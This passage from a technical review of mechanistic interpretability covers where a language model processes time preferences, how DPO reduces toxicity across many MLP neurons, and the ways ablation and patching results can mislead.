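where λ is a weight that usually shrinks as the delay grows. If λ is 0.9 for six months and 0.1 for ten years, $20,000 in six months is worth 18,000 and $500,000 in ten years is worth 50,000, so a model with these weights picks the later payment. The researchers studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers, and asked it about time in several ways.

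The most detailed prompt puts the model in charge of a household's finances. It offers two payments like those above and often adds a deadline, for example that the choice should bring the most benefit within eight months. Much shorter prompts ask what an organisation should focus on and offer one option about immediate problems and another about building for the future. A third kind of prompt names a goal, such as cooking dinner for the family or becoming a top chef, and asks whether it is short-term or long-term, which involves no preference.

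| | Household investment | Short either-or question | Classifying a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Activation patching, 71 pairs | Gradient estimates | Activation patching, 160 pairs |
| Answer | Option label | Option label | "short" or "long" |
| Strongest attention layers | 24, 21 | 24, 22 | 24, 26, 30, 18 |
| Strongest MLP layers | 35, 31 | 34, 35 | 18, 8, 10, 27, 9, 11 |

These results are for whole attention and MLP layers. On the investment prompts, corrupting the attention output of layer 24 had the largest effect, scoring about 0.56 on a scale where restoring the whole residual stream scores close to 1. The next largest effects came from the attention of layer 21 (0.31), MLP layer 35 (0.27) and MLP layer 31 (0.24).

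Attention in layer 24 is important for all three kinds of prompt, but the important MLP layers are in the middle of the network when the model classifies a goal and at the end otherwise. Rios-Sialer and colleagues warn that the change of task may not be the cause, because the experiments also differ in prompt structure and length. The results therefore don't establish that the model prefers with its late MLP layers and classifies with its middle ones.

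Even within the classification experiment, where the model, task and wording stay the same, the layers that stand out depend on which token positions researchers patch. The prompts have 34 tokens, and MLP layers 8 to 11 stand out only when the patch covers all 34 positions. When it covers just the last position, the strongest consistent MLP effects are in layers 27, 28 and 31.

The middle layers probably stand out because the patch restores part of the meaning of the words that differ between the two prompts, here the description of the goal. This may also explain the early MLP effects on planted errors. Similarly, Rios-Sialer and colleagues exclude layer 0 from their comparison because its large effect reflects the difference in wording. Layers 8 to 11 could be a later stage of processing the same words. Residual stream patches fit this explanation, because they take effect at the words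 of the goal in layers 0 to 19 and at the last position only from about layer 20.

The long-term and short-term goals in the classification pairs also differ in vocabulary. In 46 per cent of the pairs, the long-term goal involves a career or mastery, with words such as "top" and "professional", while the short-term goals tend to be domestic. Some of the components may therefore respond to words about achievement. This objection is weaker for the attention of layer 24, because it also matters on the investment prompts, which contain no such words.

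### Adding or removing a deadline

A comparison within the investment prompts comes closer to isolating the wording. Both prompts state a deadline in 57 of the 71 pairs, and neither does in 10. Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the MLP layers in each group and measured entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Entropy reached about 1.4 (in natural-log units) in the pairs with deadlines, equivalent to four equally likely tokens, but only 0.3 in the pairs without deadlines, which is close to certainty about a single token. The attention effects remained in the pairs without deadlines and peaked sharply at layers 21 and 22.

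They conclude that the MLP layers process the deadline and that the preference itself depends mainly on attention. Four fifths of the pairs contain deadlines, so if this is right, most of the evidence for MLP layers 31 and 35 is about how the model reads an instruction.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Ten pairs are very few, and entropy measures how uncertain the model is, not which payment it prefers. The peak for the pairs with deadlines was at layer 20, well below the layers in question. The gradient estimates also pointed to late MLP layers for the short either-or questions, which state no deadline. Those estimates are weak too, because they spread the effect over a very large number of components, each accounting for less than 1 per cent of the total.

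A better experiment would keep the household prompt and change only the final instruction, from choosing the better investment to naming the one that pays out later. The amounts, delays, option labels and prompt length could then stay almost the same. If the important MLP layers still differed between the two instructions, the change of task would be the most likely reason.

### Where time is readable and where it can be steered

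As with pain and pleasure, the best place to influence the choice between short-term and long-term options was different from the best place to read the distinction. A probe on the residual stream told the two kinds of option apart with 99.2 per cent accuracy at layer 26. This evidence is stronger than that from the pain and pleasure probes, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested theirs on new prompts, and probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance. But accuracy was already about 80 per cent at layer 0, which has barely processed the text, so much of the signal must come from the words in the options.

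Steering worked best in layers 19 to 22. At layer 22, it multiplied the odds of the long-term option by about 3.4, but it became much less effective from layer 23 onwards. The distinction is still easy to read at layer 26, but changing it there may come too late because the model has already turned the information into a choice. This result concerns the residual stream and does not identify particular heads or MLP layers.

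The researchers also tracked the choice across the last tokens of the prompt. At the marker that closes the user's turn, the residual stream separates time horizons from seconds to centuries, but the model's eventual choices overlap. A few tokens later, where the assistant's turn begins, the two choices form separate clusters, which the researchers interpret as the point where the model commits to a choice. However, just after that point the choices are separable even at layer 0, well before the layers where patching has an effect, so at least some of the separation must reflect features of the prompt that predict the choice.

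### Comparing options and selecting one

Attention in layer 24 matters both when the model chooses an investment and when it classifies a goal. It might represent time in both tasks, or it might help the model choose between two answers on any topic. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave this open. They also found that probes on the residual stream in layers 19 to 31 could detect with about 95 per cent accuracy whether a chain of reasoning was reliable. Reliability is unrelated to time preference, so the region also holds other information.

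To separate the two explanations, researchers need a control task that also asks the model to choose between two listed options but doesn't require the evaluation they are studying. For moral judgement, the control could be a non-moral choice between A and B with an obvious answer. The invented numbers below show how to use this control.

| Accuracy in per cent | Moral choice | Plain A/B choice |
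|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 95 |
| Located heads removed | 50 | 80 |
| Random heads removed | 85 | 90 |

Removing the located heads lowers the score by 40 points on the moral choice and 15 on the plain one. Removing random heads lowers each score by 5 points, so 35 and 10 points of those drops are due to the located heads in particular. The 10 points on the plain choice suggest that these heads help the model select an answer from a list. The other 25 points on the moral choice are the evidence that they also contribute to moral judgement.

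*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* studied 14 models and found that removing the attention heads it located for moral judgement also harms plain A/B choices, but only partly. These heads therefore help the model choose between listed options in general, so not all of the loss on moral questions can be attributed to damaged moral evaluation.

Accuracy can also mislead in such a comparison. If the model is far more certain about the plain question than the moral one, its answer to the plain question can stay the same even when the logits change by an equal amount, just as 17 remained the answer after the edit when it was well ahead of 15. Researchers should therefore compare changes in the logit difference, or use plain questions on which the model is about as certain as on the moral ones. They also need to swap the labels, so that a preference for the label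 "A" isn't mistaken for a preference about the content.

The order of the options is a serious concern for the investment choices. In a separate test with 960 prompts, Rios-Sialer and colleagues set some deadlines at one to five years, so only the six-month payment could arrive in time. The model still chose the ten-year payment in 47 to 53 per cent of cases, mostly because it favoured a position in the list. A patch that changes the answer to such a prompt may transfer a tendency to choose the first option instead of a preference for earlier money.

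Huang and Liu avoid this problem because their prompts list no options. Zeroing the neurons they studied also left the answers to a few arithmetic, copying and comparison questions correct, although a larger arithmetic test showed noticeable changes in some cases.

The pain and pleasure game has no equivalent control. One could be a version in which choosing 3 loses two points instead of causing pain, so that 2 is again the better answer. If the pain-to-pleasure direction shifted that choice just as strongly, we could learn little about pain or pleasure from its effect in the original game.

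## Which layers and neurons preference training changes

To find which parts of a network change during preference training, researchers use the same interventions they use to locate judgements, but they compare two models on one text instead of one model on two texts.

### Direct preference optimisation

Most of this work studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method often trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. DPO skips that step and trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt x: a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. For each answer, it compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the original, π_ref:

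r(x, y) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

This is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss for the pair is

loss = −log σ( β·[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. Before training, both values of r are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the values become 0.69 and −0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

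The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two answers, so it doesn't favour any particular layer. It also doesn't require the model to grade anything.

### Patching between two models

Researchers can copy activations between the original and trained models in either direction. As with patching between prompts, copying an activation from the trained model into the original tests whether it is sufficient for the new behaviour. Copying one from the original into the trained model tests whether the activation it replaces is necessary.

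In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied the KV cache, which holds the keys and values that attention heads read from earlier positions, between original and trained models in both directions. They tested 12 narrow behaviours in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. When the original model used the cache of a model trained to answer in German, it answered in German. When the trained model used the original's cache, it mostly stopped doing so. Skills such as extracting records into a structured format generally did not transfer, which suggests that they depend on the trained weights while the model writes its answer.

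The effect came mostly from a few positions whose tokens are the same in every training example, such as the system prompt and the tokens that mark the turns of a chat. However, the models relied less on the cache when Loos and Eberle used higher learning rates or trained all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, so the location of a behaviour can depend on how the model was trained. The method also can't separate the effects of MLP layers from those of attention heads, because the cache at each position depends on both in all the layers below.

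### The account based on a few toxic neurons

The best-studied case at the level of neurons is training a model to write less toxic text. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a linear probe to separate toxic from harmless comments in GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). They then looked for MLP neurons whose output vectors point in nearly the same direction as the probe. Multiplying these vectors by the unembedding matrix gave mostly swear words and insults.

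The DPO training used pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, with an ordinary continuation preferred and a toxic one rejected. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the weights barely changed. Each set of weights, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training.

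Lee and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 had learned to bypass these neurons. Training left each toxic neuron's pattern k almost unchanged but shifted the residual stream h, so the match k·h fell and the neurons became less active. The shift came from tiny changes to the output vectors of many neurons in earlier MLP layers. Most of these earlier neurons had slightly negative activations, so their output vectors had to move in the direction opposite to the shift. The researchers found no such shift in Llama-2-7B, where the toxic neurons became less active because both readings that determine a gated neuron's value fell.

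One test of this account multiplied the patterns k of seven toxic neurons in the trained GPT-2 by ten, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458. The trained model can therefore still write toxic text, but this doesn't show that training reduced toxicity by making toxic neurons less active, because amplifying them tenfold might bring back toxic text however training had suppressed it. Similar interventions in Llama-2 raised the score from 0.138 to at most 0.244, less than halfway back to its score of 0.359 before training.

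### Ablating the toxic neurons

If DPO reduces toxicity by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, lowering them in the original model should reduce toxicity by as much. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Toxic Neurons* by setting 128 toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium to the average activations they have after DPO. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.404, only a fifth of the reduction from DPO. Zeroing the neurons also achieved less than a quarter of that reduction, with a score of 0.409 after zeroing all 128 and 0.398 after zeroing only the 36 with positive activations.

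*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) extended the test to four models. Patching the 256 neurons most similar to the probe produced 23.9 per cent of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3.1 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. Model size doesn't explain these differences, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of MLP neurons. The Mistral figure is slightly uncertain because the main results give a toxicity score of 0.191 after DPO, but an appendix gives 0.221, which would raise the share to 18.2 per cent.

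*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, a 2024 workshop abstract on the same question, attributes a much-quoted 31.8 per cent of "toxicity reduction" to deactivating toxic neurons, but does not define how it measures the reduction. The share depends heavily on the measure. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, Yang and colleagues attribute only 4.9 per cent of the reduction along the probe's direction to toxic neurons that became less active, but patching the 36 positively activated toxic neurons gave 18 per cent of the reduction in the toxicity score. The score includes the neurons' effects on later layers, while the projection onto the probe's direction includes only what they write directly.

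The EMNLP figures are better to cite because they cover four models and readers can recompute them from the published scores. They aren't directly comparable with the 2024 results, which used 128 neurons and a different toxicity classifier.

### Small changes across many neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much less each neuron wrote along the probe's direction after training:

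reduction = (m_before·v_before − m_after·v_after)·w / |w|

Here m is the neuron's activation, v is its output vector and w is the probe. They sorted the neurons whose contribution decreased into four groups, according to whether v points with or against w and whether m was positive or negative before training. The invented numbers below show how neurons in each group can reduce toxicity if v stays the same.

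| Direction of v | v·w/\|w\| | m before → after | Contribution before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.5 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.15 → 0.10 |
| Toxic | 0.5 | −0.10 → −0.14 | −0.05 → −0.07 |
| Anti-toxic | −0.5 | 0.30 → 0.36 | −0.15 → −0.18 |
| Anti-toxic | −0.5 | −0.10 → −0.06 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

Toxic neurons account for only part of the first row. In the real models, 52 to 58 per cent of all MLP neurons contributed less toxicity after DPO, and the rest contributed more. The net reduction is the small difference between these two large effects. This reduction grows towards the later layers, but that may be partly because the probe comes from the last layer.

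Yang and colleagues then set the neurons in the original models to their average activations after DPO. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores.

| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
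| All other neurons patched | 0.853 | 0.536 | 0.686 | 0.611 |

Patching the four groups matches or exceeds the effect of DPO in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B and comes close in the other two models. This is weaker evidence for a mechanism than it seems, because the groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell. Even if training had shifted the activations at random, about half of the neurons would have contributed less toxicity, and patching only those would probably have lowered the score. The shifts were almost uncorrelated with how closely a neuron's vector matched the probe (0.004 at most), and Yang and colleagues call them "largely random".

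A fairer test would patch both halves together. If the average MLP activations explain the effect of DPO, the score should then match the trained model's. Any remaining difference must come from the attention heads or from how activations vary between prompts.

Another of their experiments avoids this selection problem because it doesn't use the trained model. They changed the activations of 55 per cent of the neurons in the original Llama-3.1-8B by 1 per cent, each in the direction that reduced toxicity along the probe. The score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. Tiny changes across many neurons can be enough to match DPO's score, although this doesn't prove that DPO works in the same way. The edit damaged the model's other text more than DPO did. A measure of overlap with real Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.225 to 0.196 after the edit and to 0.221 after DPO.

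### The claim that alignment sits in one middle layer

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, argues for a much narrower location. He compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its instruction-tuned version on 80 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences. For each pair, he measured the margin

log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)

and then replaced the hidden states of one layer in the original model with those from the tuned model. The margin rose most in the middle layers, and he concludes that alignment is concentrated around layer 8.

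Eighty pairs and one pair of models are little evidence for a claim about alignment. The type of training is also unclear. The text describes the tuned model as a product of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, but a figure caption calls it a DPO model. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow requests and use a chat format, so a difference between these two models may not come from human preferences.

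The main statistical evidence for layer 8 is a LASSO regression, which predicts the gain in margin from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. LASSO penalises large coefficients and sets many to exactly zero. Only layer 8 has a non-zero coefficient, but it is negative (−0.18), so pairs on which the two models differ more at layer 8 tend to have smaller gains. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difference produces the gain. The zeros also don't show that the other layers are irrelevant, because LASSO may keep only one of several layers that carry similar information.

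Chaudhury also claims that alignment occupies only a few dimensions, because copying just four principal components of the tuned activations reproduced nearly the whole effect. These components contain about 15 per cent of the variance according to the text, but the accompanying table gives 0.986 and refers to layer 9. The result would be remarkable if the correct figure were 15 per cent, but unsurprising if it were 98.6 per cent, because the four components would then be almost a complete copy of the activations.

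The controls don't resolve this either. Replacing the original model's activations with themselves cannot change anything. Random noise had almost no effect on the margin, but it could make both answers equally unlikely and leave their difference near zero.

### What a whole-layer patch brings with it

A more basic problem is that the hidden state after layer 8 is the whole residual stream, including everything that layers 0 to 7 have added. Replacing it at every position gives the same result as running layers 0 to 8 of the tuned model and then layers 9 to 15 of the original, so the patch tests the training of nine layers at once. If patching after layer 7 produces 70 per cent of the full effect and patching after layer 8 produces 75 per cent, layer 8 has added only 5 percentage points.

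The same reasoning makes the reported pattern puzzling. A patch after layer 15 leaves only the final rescaling and the unembedding from the original model, so it should give nearly the same margin as the tuned model. Chaudhury reports that patching the late layers has little effect. Unless tuning changed those last two steps a lot, the tuned model's margin must barely differ from the original's on these pairs. The large effect in the middle would then come from a hybrid that favours the preferred answers more strongly than either model does. The mismatch between the hybrid's two halves could produce this effect.

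Patches in the other direction, from the original model into the tuned one, had minimal effect. Chaudhury takes this as evidence that alignment information flows one way. But if the tuned model keeps its preferences after receiving the original model's state at layer 8, the tuned layers above 8 can produce those preferences without the tuned layers below it, which would count against a bottleneck at layer 8.

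To isolate what training changed in layer 8, a researcher could put only that layer's tuned weights into the original model. Repeating this for each layer, and then restoring the original weights one layer at a time in the tuned model, would show much more clearly what training changed in each layer.

### Changed layers and judging layers

Even a complete list of the layers that training changes could miss the layers that compute a judgement. The comparison of Themis with Llama-3-8B showed a milder form of this mismatch. Suppose layer 18 raises the rating of good texts by 2 points both before and after training. Ablating it would disrupt the ratings of either model, but swapping its output between the two models would not affect the ratings.

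The toxicity studies measure what a model writes, not how it rates comments. Their probes identified toxic comments with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy in the original models, so the information needed to recognise toxicity was present before DPO. Chaudhury's margin likewise measures how likely the model is to write each answer, which can differ from the grade the model would give it.

Researchers could connect the two questions by having the original and the trained model rate the same minimal pairs. They would first locate the components that affect the rating in each model, then swap those components' outputs between the models. If the models' ratings differ but the swap doesn't change them, the cause of the difference must lie elsewhere in the network.

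## Why an ablation result can mislead

When researchers remove a component, the size of the change in output depends on what the component does, what value they put in its place, and how later layers respond. Removing a component can therefore have a large effect even if the component carries no judgement, or appear to have no effect even if it does. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from tasks simpler than rating a text, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

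### Damage from the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can harm the output. The first, deletion, is the loss of information about the input, and only this harm reflects what the component contributed. The second, spoofing, inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

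To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the output with the component set to a and the normal output

Replacing a component's output with any constant, including zero, removes all the information it carries about the input. The constant with the lowest average loss does the least damage of any replacement that ignores the input, because randomly choosing among several constants can't give a lower average loss than using the best one every time. Any extra damage from zeroing must therefore be spoofing, meaning that the zero value disrupts later layers beyond the effect of the lost information.

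The comparison of methods covered the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small in the name task, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". A matched prompt is the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a percentage of damage from this method (median component) | Rank correlation with the matched prompt |
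|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Output on an unrelated prompt from the task | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Output on a matched prompt | 88.9 | 1 |
| Best constant | 100 | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89 per cent of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. Zeroing also noticeably changed the components' order of importance. Matched prompts come close to the best constant, which is a good reason to use minimal pairs. But a matched prompt shares words with the original, so it doesn't remove all of the original information.

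Like mean and resample ablation, replacing a layer's output with the best constant preserves the part of that output that is the same for every text, so it can't show whether the model could produce a rating without the layer.

Ablating with trained constants may also work less well for whole circuits. Mueller and colleagues trained each constant with the rest of the network intact, then used the constants together to ablate many components. A value that suits an intact network may not suit one with most of its parts replaced, which may be one reason the trained constants did no better than means in their benchmark.

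The choice of replacement value also affects how large a circuit appears. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

### Zeroing can reverse a signal or strengthen it

Zeroing may not remove the signal a researcher is studying. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) demonstrate this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* on a task close to judgement. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classified statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two MLP neurons. Replacing those neurons' values with their values from the partner statement removed 53 to 57 per cent of the model's preference for the right answer.

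Ahmad and colleagues place every possible replacement on a single scale, which they call the dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's value on the current prompt, a′ is its value on the partner prompt, m is the midpoint between them, and v is the value that replaces a. The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its normal value, −1 if it takes its value from the partner prompt, and 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements.

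Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2, so it now signals "false" twice as strongly as it does on the false statement. Zeroing it on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the researcher meant to remove. If the two values are 4.5 and 3.5, the doses are −8 and +8.

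Mean ablation shifts a neuron's value by about 0 on average, but it can still cause a large shift in a pair whose values are close together. Setting the neuron to the midpoint of each pair avoids this. Researchers could do the same for a whole MLP layer by replacing its two output vectors with their average, at least where they have minimal pairs.

### Later layers respond to the loss

An ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single layers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model while it completed factual statements. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer's logit with how far that logit fell when the layer was removed. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output, but for most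 layers and prompts it was smaller.

The network made up for the loss in two ways. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer's logit, which gave the Hydra effect its name. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the researchers removed attention from the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers.

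Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for individual attention heads:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, on ordinary text. But it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the removal.

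Part of this response needs no attention head or MLP layer at all. The model's final rescaling step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division shrinks everything else less. For a head in the last layer with no other component after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

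where S′ is the value after removal. With an old logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.2, and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.2 = 0.096. Removing a helpful head has raised the logit.

Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where it contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens when they resampled the head's output, on 99 per cent when they replaced it with the mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to rescaling. Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5 per cent in their own experiment, but they swapped a neuron's value for its partner's, which makes the residual stream less likely to shrink.

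### Backup or a brake that was already on

Researchers often describe self-repair as a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components were active all along, working against the signal that the ablation removes. They write a later component's contribution to the right answer as

contribution = c + γλ

where c and γ are fixed numbers and λ is the dose given to the neurons that carry the verdict. If c is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the normal run, 1 when the dose is 0, and 4 when it is −1. It looks like a backup coming to the rescue, but it follows the same straight line throughout.

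One MLP neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B-it lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 2.1 in the normal run. As researchers weakened and then reversed the original signal, this effect shrank, and the neuron eventually raised the preference by 3.9.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance in results at two other doses across the four models.

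This evidence is too narrow to support their claim that self-repair has a single explanation. They studied one task and chose candidates that write words related to truth or falsity. The straight line also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and zeroing can produce a dose far outside that range. When they tried the method on GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads it could reach followed the line.

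Layers also counteract each other in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that adjacent layers tend to write in partly opposite directions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. MLP layers seem to do most of this correcting. When the researchers removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as that contribution instead of against it.

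They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it doesn't reach in normal use, so some of the apparent compensation may be a reaction to the intervention. Correction between adjacent layers can't fully explain self-repair either, because they found no such correction in GPT-2, even though GPT-2 small has some of the best-documented backup heads.

A practical remedy is to remove the component twice, once with later components free to respond and once with their outputs held at their normal values. Huang and Liu did a version of this with two MLP layers. The difference between the two results measures the later components' response. But freezing a later layer also blocks any normal processing it does on the component's output, so neither result is a definitive measure of the component's importance.

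### Two components that supply the same signal

Single ablations can fail even without self-repair when two components are interchangeable, like the two attention heads in the earlier patching example. Adding an irrelevant component shows how to detect the problem. Suppose MLP layers A and B each write a signal when a sentence is grammatical, and later layers produce a rating of 4 if either signal is present and 2 if both are missing. Layer C has nothing to do with grammar.

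| Removed | Rating of a grammatical sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 |
| A | 4 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 4 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | 4 |
| A and B | 2 |

Removing one component at a time can't distinguish A and B from C, but removing two together can. Once A is gone, the effect of removing B rises from 0 to 2 points, while the effect of removing C stays at 0.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) turns this comparison into a search method. The method removes a group of already known components, then ranks every other component by how much its own ablation effect has grown.

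Gong and colleagues' main test uses a name task in GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified three main heads, which write the correct name, and eight backups. Removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference between the right and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. As a group, the backups were already contributing before the removal, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant.

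Ranking heads by the growth in their effects separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single ablations. The result depended on removing the right heads first. Removing other groups of three that did similar damage lowered the AUROC to 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

Freezing the identified heads at their normal outputs tests whether they carry out the repair. After the main heads were removed, freezing the eight top-ranked heads in this way lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a large spread between runs.

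The method performs less well outside this well-studied example. In eleven of twelve tests, which covered four kinds of attention head, the growth in a head's effect agreed with its measured share of the repair, but the average rank correlation across the tests was only 0.12. The researcher must also already know part of the circuit, which is a lot to require when studying judgement.

The order of removal can matter as well. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. With each removal, the backup response grew and other heads that suppress copied words did so less, until almost no suppression remained by the tenth. The effect of the tenth removal therefore includes the consequences of the previous nine.

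Testing every pair of MLP layers is realistic. A grader with 32 layers has only 496 such pairs, whereas its 1,024 attention heads would form 523,776. Testing all the MLP pairs would show whether any of the upper layers that Vasava and Jiang credit with assembling the rating can replace one another.

### Different circuits with the same score

Redundancy also means that an experiment can support two incompatible circuits. In the example above, a circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B each reproduce the rating perfectly, with a faithfulness of 1. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this happens systematically in small networks trained on logical functions, where they could enumerate the possible explanations.

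Gong and colleagues' results include a similar case in a real language model. They tested whether a circuit responds to losing the three main name heads as the full network does. The circuit with only the main heads had a gap of 0.47. Adding the eight heads whose effects grew most reduced the gap to 0.24, but adding the eight with the largest effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18.

The better-scoring heads were a poorer match for the known backups. Removing them along with the main heads gave a logit difference 1.71 away from the one produced by removing the known backups, compared with 0.99 for the heads chosen by growth and 1.24 for random heads. A researcher who looked only at the gap would have picked the wrong set.

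Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three statistical tests for a circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit outperforms the full model about as often as the full model outperforms it.
- Independence: after an ablation of the circuit, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

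Researchers applied the tests to two circuits built by hand into small networks and four discovered in trained models. The hand-built circuits behaved as expected. Of the four discovered circuits, one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The two GPT-2 small circuits, for the name task and for predicting a year later than a given one, passed none. The researchers could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the name circuit and 50 per cent from the year circuit without reducing faithfulness.

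These standards are demanding, and all four discovered circuits still did much better than random ones. In the equivalence and independence tests, a pass is less conclusive than a failure, because it means only that the test detected no problem. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss a problem.

In their knockout tests, ablating each discovered circuit did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size from the rest of the network, but not always more than ablating random circuits drawn from the whole network. Feldhus and colleagues draw the random components for their control from outside the circuit, which is the easier test for a circuit to pass.

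For the name and year tasks, ablating the discovered circuit reduced performance more than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from a matched prompt, but not when they were zero. This is probably because replacing every value makes the model run as it would on the matched prompt, while replacing only the circuit's values mixes the two prompts into a combination that the model never normally processes. A larger drop in performance therefore does not always mean a better circuit.

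### Scores that depend on the measure

Haklay and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score divided by the full model's score. Hard faithfulness is how often the circuit and the full model have the same most likely token. If the full model gives the right answer a lead of 5 logits and the circuit gives it a lead of 0.5, soft faithfulness is 0.1, but hard faithfulness is 1 because the answer is the same.

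A circuit can match the model's expected rating of 3.6 but print 3 where the model prints 4. Haklay and colleagues consider the hard version, which compares the printed ratings, closer to the model's actual behaviour.

Miller and colleagues concluded in 2024 that faithfulness scores reflect researchers' choices of method as well as the circuit itself, because seemingly minor changes to the ablation can shift the scores considerably. Reporting one circuit's scores under several replacement activations and both kinds of faithfulness would at least show readers how much the conclusion depends on those choices. Researchers should settle the choices before they see the scores, since otherwise they can pick the combination that favours their circuit.

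### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Patching one direction within a component can have an effect through a pathway that the model doesn't use on these texts, even though it seems more precise than replacing the component's whole output. Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023.

An attention head outputs two numbers, (1, 0) for a good text and (−1, 0) for a bad one. Later layers don't use the first number, but they would add any nonzero second number to the rating. Copying the head's whole output from the run on one text to the run on the other therefore doesn't change the rating.

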